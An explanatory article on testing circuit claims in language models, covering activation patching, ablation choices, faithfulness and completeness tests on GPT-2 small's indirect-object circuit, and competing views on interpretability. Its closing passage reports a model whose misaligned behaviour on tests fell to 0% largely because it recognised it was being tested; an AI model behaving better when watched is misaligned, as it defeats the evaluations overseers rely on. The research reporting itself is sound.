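# Testing causal claims about circuits in language models: how complete and how reliable the methods are

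## Circuits and the interventions that test them

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose behaviour is fixed by millions or billions of numbers called weights. These weights are set by training rather than by hand, so nobody can look up in source code how the model picks a pronoun or adds two numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the model's internals. One of the field's central ideas is the circuit, a small set of a model's internal parts, connected in a particular way, that produces a given behaviour. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which used 26 such parts to explain how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes "When Mary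 and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The claim that certain parts of a model produce a behaviour is causal. Researchers test it by changing what those parts compute, letting the rest of the model run, and observing the output.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's vector then passes through the model's layers, and researchers call it the residual stream. The usual picture of the residual stream as a shared channel, which components read from and add their results to, goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform each token's vector without using the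 others. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and computes the probabilities from them.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP layer each, so 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in all.

Components only add to the stream, so the input to each one is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the components that ran before it. The model can therefore be redrawn as a graph in which the components are nodes and an edge carries each component's output to the input of every later one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorised view; it describes exactly the same computation. Heads within a layer run in parallel, so there are no edges between them. For GPT-2 small, the graph has 11,611 edges, counting the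 token vectors as a start node and the logits as an end node. It has 32,491 if each head gets three separate inputs, two that govern where it attends and one that governs what it copies from there.

A test also needs a measure of the behaviour, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the example above, that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 4 means that the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John" (*e*⁴ ≈ 55), and a difference of 0 means the two are equally likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most when several disagree, partly because components that raise both logits equally don't affect it. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so one can speak of a head adding 1 or 2 to it. However,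 an intervention that only lowers the wrong answer's logit also raises the difference, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

### Three different claims

A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges in this graph, together with the claim that this subset is responsible for the model's output on some task. But people use "responsible" to mean several different things without distinguishing them.

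The claim that ten attention heads are the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name can mean three things. It can mean that the heads matter, so disabling them makes the model worse at the task. It can mean that they suffice, so the model can still do the task with everything else disabled. Or it can mean that they carry out a particular algorithm, in which one head detects that a name occurs twice, another steers attention away from that name, and a third copies the name that is left.

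Showing that a set of heads matters to a behaviour, that it suffices for the behaviour, and that we have correctly described what each head does are separate claims, and none follows from the others. A head that keeps track of word order may matter to every task the model can do without being sufficient for any. Ten heads may suffice and yet hardly matter, if another ten can do the same job when the first are removed. A set of heads can also both matter and suffice while the explanation of what each one does is wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda note in a footnote that establishing which connections a behaviour needs does not yet confirm which information travels along them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, and holds that if ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, the result establishes an effect of that ablation on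 the prompts tested, but "not yet a unique localisation".

### Why observation cannot settle it

Observing a model's components takes less work than intervening on them. A researcher can record a component's activations (the values it outputs) on many prompts and check whether they track a property of interest. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. If the probe predicts it well, the activations contain information about the property.

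However, the model may not use the information a probe finds. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that a representation can contain information by coincidence, and that it is hard to distinguish what the probe learned from what the model had learned. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests, where a probe on a middle layer predicts refusals almost perfectly. That layer may cause the refusals. Or an earlier layer may encode something else, such as the fact that the prompt mentions weapons, which affects both the middle layer's activations and, by another route, the refusal. The probe's results fit both explanations equally well, and more recordings of the same kind will not show which is correct.

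An intervention can test whether the middle layer's activations affect the refusal rate. If the researcher sets those activations by hand, they no longer depend on their usual causes, so any change in the refusal rate must come through the layer itself.

### One patching experiment, step by step

The main technique for testing circuits is activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt while inserting activations recorded on another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with factual recall. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and researchers use patching to find which parts of the model supply that fact. The numbers below are invented.

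1. Pick a second prompt that differs in just the respect of interest, here "The Louvre is in". It helps if the two have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.
2. Choose a measure, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is 5 on the Colosseum prompt and −5 on the Louvre prompt.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save every component's activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but when the computation reaches, say, the third MLP layer, overwrite that layer's output with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered value.
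5. Read off the measure. If it has dropped from 5 to 1, the third MLP layer carries a good deal of what distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre. If it is still 5, the layer either carries none of it or something else has made up for the loss.
6. Repeat for every other layer or head.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences are in English and about a landmark's location, so parts that handle English or location in general produce the same activations on each, and swapping those activations changes nothing. One would patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead to find the parts that track language, or compare "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" to find those that select which attribute to recall. A patching result is always about a difference between prompts, which is useful but can mislead a researcher who forgets it.

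### What to put in the activation's place

Ablation means replacing an activation to remove the information it carries. Common types are resample ablation, which inserts a value from another prompt, zero ablation, which inserts zeros, and mean ablation, which inserts the activation's average over some set of prompts.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling remove different things. Zeroing removes a component's whole output, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Later layers learned to work with that constant part during training, and zero is not a special value for them, so the model may break for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation, as Miller and colleagues explain, removes only what varies across the set of prompts. If every prompt in the set is a grammatical sentence about two people in a shop, the replacement still carries that shared information. Resampling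 removes what differs between the original prompt and another prompt, but it also inserts the other prompt's version, which may push the model towards a wrong answer.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results for the same head. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference on the current prompt, 2 on average over the dataset, and 0.5 on the alternative prompt. Counting only this direct contribution, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 3, mean ablation by 1, and resampling by 2.5.

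An older variant adds random noise to the token vectors at the model's input. It has fallen out of use, partly because the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns more generally that researchers learn little about a behaviour's circuit when the behaviour breaks because the activations have become unlike anything the model normally produces. The main argument for resampled and mean values is that they stay closer to normal. The choice of replacement value still affects the result considerably. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

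### Noising and denoising

Patching can run in either direction between two prompts: a *clean* one, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a *corrupted* one, which is an altered version of it. Noising, used in the Colosseum experiment above, puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether this disrupts the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether this restores it.

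Write *a* for the clean prompt, *a′* for the corrupted one and *M* for the component under study. *Y*(*a*) is the logit difference on the clean prompt, and *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) is the logit difference on the clean prompt when *M* takes the value it has on the corrupted one. Then noising measures the natural indirect effect,

NIE = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)),

and denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

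PIE = *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a′*).

It is tempting to regard these as the same quantity approached from two ends. They would be, if components simply added up. Heimersheim and Nanda show why they often don't, using a toy circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third. Putting invented numbers to it, let the logit difference be 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and patch only A:

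| How A and B combine | Noising A (NIE) | Denoising A (PIE) |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Both needed (AND) | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Either will do (OR) | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

A researcher who only denoises will conclude that A is irrelevant when both components are needed, and one who only noises will conclude the same when either is enough. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two effects the interaction: NIE = PIE + interaction. In the table it is 0, 4 and −4. The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, and it can be large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ by a single word,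 but 0.15 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 medium with all the names replaced.

As a first approximation, noising tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. But denoising a single late component can restore the whole behaviour even when the behaviour needs a dozen earlier ones, because the value patched in from the clean run was computed from their outputs.

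The two formulas predate transformers and come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates an effect into the paths that produce it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the effect that runs through the aspirin, a researcher would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as he would have taken while on the drug. This is close to impossible with people, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but it can be done with a neural network in two runs.

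Vig and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2020, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Given "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set individual neurons to the values they take for "man", to measure how much of the shift each one accounted for. In a companion experiment on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

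The natural indirect effect, as Pearl and Vig et al. use the term, is the effect of changing only the component while holding the prompt at its baseline. This is the quantity labelled PIE above, and a reader who moves between papers can easily swap the two.

### Nodes, edges and paths

Patching a component's output, as in all the examples so far, is a node intervention. Every later component receives the altered value, so the measured effect combines all the routes from that component to the model's output.

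An edge intervention is narrower. A component's input is a sum, so a researcher can replace a single term, giving that component the sender's corrupted output while all others still get the clean one. This distinguishes structures that look identical under node patching. Suppose that patching head A changes the output, and so does patching a later head B that reads from A. A may affect the output only through B, or it may write to the output directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. Patching the direct edge from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

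A path intervention is narrower still, targeting a single chain of edges from input to output. Pearl's paper already described this idea as path-specific effects. Each variable on the chosen path responds to the new input through that path, while its other incoming edges carry values from the old input. For a transformer, this means redrawing the graph as a tree in which every path has its own copy of each component. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is often infeasible. Terminology varies here too, since many authors use "path patching" for what is an edge intervention in the sense above.

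### Scoring a whole circuit

To test whether a circuit suffices, researchers ablate everything outside it on a clean prompt and see how much of the behaviour is left. The result is the circuit's faithfulness, usually on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the intact model:

faithfulness = (*Y*_circuit − *Y*_corrupted) / (*Y*_clean − *Y*_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 for the clean run, 0 for the corrupted run and 3.2 for the circuit alone, the score is (3.2 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.8, which can be read as the circuit recovering 80% of the behaviour. The drop looks steeper in terms of odds, which fall from about 55 to 1 in favour of the right answer to about 25 to 1. Some papers leave out the corrupted baseline and report the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's. That also gives 80% here, but only because the baseline is 0. If the corrupted run had scored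 −2, the percentage would still be 80, but the formula would give 5.2 / 6, or 0.87.

One could instead start from a corrupted prompt and restore clean values in the circuit's components. Miller and colleagues note that the restored signal can then also flow onward through edges outside the circuit. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit during a clean run prevents this.

The score can exceed 1 because some attention heads consistently push against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. Suppose the helpful components add 8 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 4, which leaves the model at 4. A circuit with helpful components worth 5 and no harmful ones scores 5 / 4 = 1.25. Worse, a circuit with exactly half of the helpful contribution and no harmful components scores a perfect 1.0, despite missing half the mechanism. Heimersheim and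 Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Comparing the model's full output before and after the ablation would penalise deviations in either direction, but it also picks up a lot of variation unrelated to the task.

Faithfulness also does not measure whether the intact model depends on the circuit. Testing that requires ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports this separately as "kill", which is the drop in performance from patching the circuit divided by the drop from patching every candidate component. If the circuit that scored 0.8 is patched out and the model's logit difference only falls from 4 to 3, then kill is 1 / 4, or 0.25. The model therefore depends little on these ten heads, even though they can do most of the task by themselves.

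## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and its three tests

The sentence about Mary and John has become the standard test case for circuit research. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, calls it "the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature". Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence and proposed three tests that such an explanation should pass. They reported that their own circuit failed the hardest version of one test.

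### The task and the algorithm

The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the model must predict the indirect object, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary". The opening clause introduces two names in either order, the main clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the model should finish the sentence with the other. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled in using 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects.

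Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. Its mean probability for the right name was only 49%. Most of the rest presumably went to words that are neither name, which the logit difference does not measure.

A person could solve the task in three steps, and the claim is that the circuit implements them:

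1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

To ablate a head, or "knock it out" in their terms, the researchers replaced its output with its mean output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". A mean over IOI sentences would hide which name occurs twice but still preserve the information that one does. In an early version of the work, they used that mean, and knocking out the heads that detect the repetition seemed to have little effect.

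### Working backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked back, looking at each stage for earlier heads that directly affect the ones they had already found. They used path patching, which works like an edge intervention except that the sender's signal may also pass through any MLP layers on its way to the receiver. Testing one sender takes four runs:

1. Run the model on a sentence with three unrelated names and save the activations.
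2. Do the same with the matching IOI sentence.
3. Run the IOI sentence again with every head frozen at its saved value, except the sender, which gets its value from the three-name sentence. Save what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time, overwrite the receiver's input with what arrived in the third run, let everything after it recompute, and read off the logit difference.

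The freezing blocks all routes through other heads. If the average logit difference over more than 200 sentence pairs falls, the sender's direct signal to the receiver helps the model with the task.

The researchers took the logits as the first receiver, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from 0) greatly lowered the logit difference. These heads attend strongly to the correct name, with an average attention of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads Name Mover Heads. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 instead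 raised the logit difference, because these two heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. The researchers guess that these Negative Name Mover Heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers then looked for what makes the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. A head's attention depends on how well a query, computed at the current token, matches a key at each earlier token, and the head copies a value from the tokens that match. Using path patching with the Name Movers' queries as the receiver, the researchers found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the researchers named them S-Inhibition Heads, where S is the subject, John.

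The signal from these four heads could identify John by name or by position, as "avoid John" or "avoid the fourth word". Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences and found that position counts for more than the name. When they replaced all the names at random but kept the order, only the position information was still right, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they swapped the two names in the first clause, the name was still right but the position pointed to Mary, and the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred John. When both the name and the position pointed to Mary, the logit difference was −3.16.

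The S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "John", so something must already have written the first John's position there. Path patching into their values led to four more heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If "A B" has occurred and "A" appears again, it attends to "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. It relies on an earlier head that records, at each token, which token came just before. In this circuit, heads 2.2 and 4.11 do this. The induction heads' output here indicates the position of the first "John" rather than predicting the next word. Finally, path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' keys added 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clear.

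| Class | Heads | Role in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
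| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter once the Name Movers are gone |

That makes 26 heads, or 18% of the model's 144. The circuit includes each head only at the position where it does its job, which brings it down to 1.1% of all the pairs of a head and a position. (The conference website's abstract for Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads, but the paper lists 26.)

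### The discovery of the backups

Most of the classes contain several heads with much the same role. To check that they had not missed any such heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once. The model's logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads wrote the answer and removing them should have removed most of the model's ability to do the task.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model, and heads that had barely affected the logits before now contributed the most. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, only four of the eight behave much like Name Movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours John, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

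Later work calls this partial recovery after an ablation self-repair. It happens because later components change what they contribute, and the backups account for only part of it. The two negative heads also push down the right name less once the Name Movers are gone, and 10.7 even starts to help. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to the negative heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that the backups also move names on more varied text, so "backup" describes their role in this task only.

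Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them, but they did not test this. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which proposes a method for finding backups. When they removed the three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57. When they removed the eight backups as well, the drop was 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each head separately.

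### Faithfulness

Path patching on the intact model had missed eight of the 26 heads, and there could be more. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted tests for the circuit as a whole. Let *M* be the model and *C* the circuit, and let *F*(*C*) be the mean logit difference over the IOI sentences when every head outside *C* is ablated. Then *F*(*M*) is the intact model's 3.56. A circuit is faithful if

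|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

is small. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. This is the simpler kind of percentage, with no corrupted baseline subtracted. Both terms are also averages over all the sentences, so a circuit that does too well on some and too badly on others can still have a small gap.

They also built a naive circuit without the backups, the negative heads or the three heads with unclear attention patterns. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, yet its logit difference is only 0.1 from the model's, so it is more faithful than the full circuit. The negative heads probably explain this. Removing those two heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. The naive circuit lacks them too, but it also lacks some of the heads that help, and the two effects roughly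 cancel. Faithfulness alone would therefore have given no reason to include the backups.

### Completeness

A complete circuit contains all the components the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues show why faithfulness cannot establish completeness, using the example of a model with two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, joined by OR. The model does the task if either circuit works. Each circuit is a chain that stops working if it loses any part. Say the logit difference is 4 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise.

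Suppose a researcher finds *C*₁ and misses *C*₂. With everything outside *C*₁ ablated, the logit difference is still 4, so *C*₁ is perfectly faithful. But the model uses *C*₂ as well, and the way to find this out is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and see whether they still agree. Write *K* for the set of components removed from both:

| Removed (*K*) | Model without *K* | *C*₁ without *K* | *C*₁ and *C*₂ together, without *K* |
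|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *C*₁ | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Removing *C*₁ leaves the first researcher's circuit empty, while the model carries on with *C*₂. The circuit that contains both chains still matches the model. The definition generalises this. A circuit is complete if, for every subset *K* of *C*, the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

is small, where ∖ means "without". Faithfulness is the special case in which *K* is empty.

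This test is hard to run in full because it covers every subset *K* of the circuit's heads. A circuit of *n* heads has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about 67 million for 26 heads and more than a trillion for 40. Each subset requires two averages over a set of sentences, one for the circuit without *K* and one for the model without *K*. Testing heads only singly or in pairs is not enough, because the circuit and the model may differ only when a particular combination is removed, as with the three Name Movers.

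Wang and colleagues drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes such as all the Name Movers, and ran a greedy search for the worst case. The greedy search builds *K* one head at a time. At each step, it draws ten random heads from those still in the circuit and removes the one that scores highest. The text describes this score as the incompleteness, but the appendix's pseudocode uses the change in the circuit's own logit difference. They ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness.

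The circuit looked complete when tested with random subsets and whole classes of heads, which all gave small scores. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The match with the 87% for faithfulness is a coincidence. Removing a certain handful of heads from both the circuit and the model therefore leaves their logit differences almost as far apart as the intact model's whole preference for the right name.

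The naive circuit did much worse than the full circuit on the two easier kinds of subset. After random or class-by-class knockouts, the model did far better than the naive circuit, as one would expect if backups take over in the model and the naive circuit has none. But under the greedy search, the naive and full circuits had similarly large scores. The full circuit's good result on whole classes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one of those classes is the Name Movers, and the researchers had found the backups by removing the Name Movers and then added the backups to the circuit.

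It remains unclear what the circuit is missing. The worst subsets mix heads from different classes. One consists of two Name Movers (9.6 and 9.9), two Induction Heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a Previous Token Head (2.2). Wang and colleagues could not say what the heads in such a set have in common and left the question to future work.

### Minimality

A circuit that contained the entire model would be perfectly faithful and complete, so a third test has to rule out passengers. One might remove each head in turn and look for a change, but redundancy spoils this too. In the OR example, removing any single part of *C*₁ changes nothing as long as *C*₂ works, and the reverse is also true, so every part would look unnecessary. Minimality therefore allows other components to be removed first. For every component *v* in the circuit there must be some subset *K* of the other components for which

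|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

is large. The first term is the circuit without *K* and *v*, and the second is the circuit without *K* alone. For a part of *C*₁, choose *K* = *C*₂. The remaining circuit is *C*₁, with a logit difference of 4, and removing the part takes it to 0. So the circuit with both chains is minimal.

For most of the 26 heads, the rest of the head's own class works well as *K*. With the other three S-Inhibition Heads removed, the circuit's logit difference is 1.01. Removing 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24, a change of 0.77, or 22% of the model's 3.56. All 26 heads pass the 1% threshold that Wang and colleagues set, but some pass only narrowly. With all the Name Movers and negative heads removed, also removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1.1% of the model's logit difference.

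Minimality is a much easier test to pass than completeness, because each head needs only one favourable *K*, whereas a single unfavourable *K* makes a circuit incomplete. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. Head 9.6 passes because removing it after the other two Name Movers raises the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although removing a Name Mover would be expected to lower it.

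### What the analysis left out

All three tests cover only attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on these because the task depends on moving information between tokens, which only attention does. They left the MLP layers running, along with the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before it enters a component. So the 26 heads keep 87% of the performance with all 12 MLP layers still running.

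A brief check in the appendix suggests that the MLP layers matter a lot. Ablating the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the other eleven had little effect, but ablating all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, and the model could no longer do the task. The paper does not explain what they contribute.

The three tests do not show that the heads do what their labels say. The evidence for the labels varies by class of head. For the Name Movers, the copying experiment directly supports the label. For the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, the researchers checked attention patterns on repeated sequences of random tokens, and most of the heads behaved as expected, though head 0.10 did not. For lack of time, they skipped further checks, including whether the Duplicate Token Heads' weights compare tokens for a match and whether those heads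 copy information about position. They also did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to serve as a pointer, or fully explain the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads.

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, as the three-step algorithm describes, repeating the right name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John gives her something. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the mean logit difference fell to 1.23. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This supports the idea that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but it is weaker evidence about which heads do so. Wang and colleagues concede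 that, with enough effort, they could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also cannot fully explain the result, because the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" too, which the original analysis does not cover.

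## The main views on how far circuit claims can be trusted

The IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance but fails the hardest version of its completeness test. Researchers disagree about how to interpret results like this, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they want different things from an explanation.

### A partial account that better methods will complete

People who publish circuits, search algorithms and benchmarks mostly treat a circuit that passes its tests as an incomplete description of something real. Wang and colleagues left their circuit's missing parts to future work, and Gong and colleagues took up the search for backups. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) similarly think the whole field has made progress but needs better methods. Their co-authors include Heimersheim, Nanda and Joseph Miller,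 who have written elsewhere about how patching results or faithfulness scores can mislead.

The best argument for this view is that the result of an intervention stays true whatever later experiments find. If patching head 9.9 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference on a set of sentences, it still does so after someone finds a backup for 9.9. Further tests can also reveal components that earlier ones missed, as they did with the backup heads. And researchers who study neural networks have advantages that most scientists lack. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that they can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like.

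However, this only works if most errors in published circuits are omissions. More searching will find missing heads, but it won't correct a wrong account of what the known heads do.

### Results that partly reflect the method

Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the researcher's choices, since it can change with small details of the ablation. The same head can have very different measured effects under zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling, so a researcher who keeps every head whose effect exceeds a cut-off may include that head with one method and leave it out with another.

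Méloux and colleagues (2025) raise a separate problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They found that several different circuits can pass the same tests in small networks. On this view, a good score shows that a circuit is one candidate for the mechanism, but does not yet show that it is the right one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match, so that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the model's. For example, one program might find the larger of two numbers by subtracting the second from the first and checking the sign, while another sorts the numbers and returns the last. Comparing their outputs can't reveal which program is running. Most circuit scores compare only outputs, although researchers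 also intervene on intermediate steps.

Some dependence on method may be unavoidable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can interpret a network only to a given level of precision, on a given measure of precision, and that both choices depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. So two researchers could report different circuits without either being wrong, as long as each states the choices behind the result. It is a problem when a paper reports "the circuit" for a task as if its result did not depend on such choices.

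### Every part should survive the strictest test

Leo Gao sets a much higher standard in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI, but the post is a personal statement.

Gao describes two kinds of test for explanations of a model's internals. The first is for features, the patterns of activation that researchers take to represent concepts. A researcher writes an explanation of when a feature activates, simulates its activations from that explanation alone, and puts the simulated values into the model. The second is for circuits, and uses causal scrubbing or a successor to it to replace every activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Both tests check whether the model still performs as well as before, because anything the explanation leaves out or gets wrong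 should lower performance.

Gao says that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics the field can devise. He thinks researchers should still aim for those metrics, but a test that every method fails can't be used to rank methods, so for now they have to use weaker tests and keep making them stricter. He therefore regards a circuit that has passed only a weaker test as a step towards a full explanation. He also notes that researchers have little incentive to apply stricter tests, since they may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, and he wants the field to value rigour more.

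Gao's main argument for seeking full explanations of models compares them to a debugger. A programmer who inserts print statements learns a little from each run and often builds up a misleading picture, while one who uses a debugger can see at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full explanations would do the same for models, particularly when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour. He also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

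As evidence of progress, he compares the IOI circuit with his team's more recent work on sparse models, in which most weights are zero. The IOI circuit contains 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The sparse models' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The ablation is also stricter, because Gao's team used replacement values averaged over the whole training text, not just the task's sentences, so those values carry less information about the task.

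But the team trained these models from scratch to be easier to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. He also says that mean ablation over the training text is still weaker than full causal scrubbing, and that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

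A commenter on Gao's post objects that full understanding is unattainable. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to understand all of its detail, in order to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The commenter had once hoped that looser arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads, both of which occur even in GPT-2 small. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

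### Partial understanding is enough if it helps on real models

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also used to pursue full reverse-engineering. In late 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had changed course because it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It now judges a method by whether it helps with a concrete task on a capable model.

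Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, by its developer Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had no circuit for how the model recognises a test, and only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside it. A more elaborate method, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, did no better.

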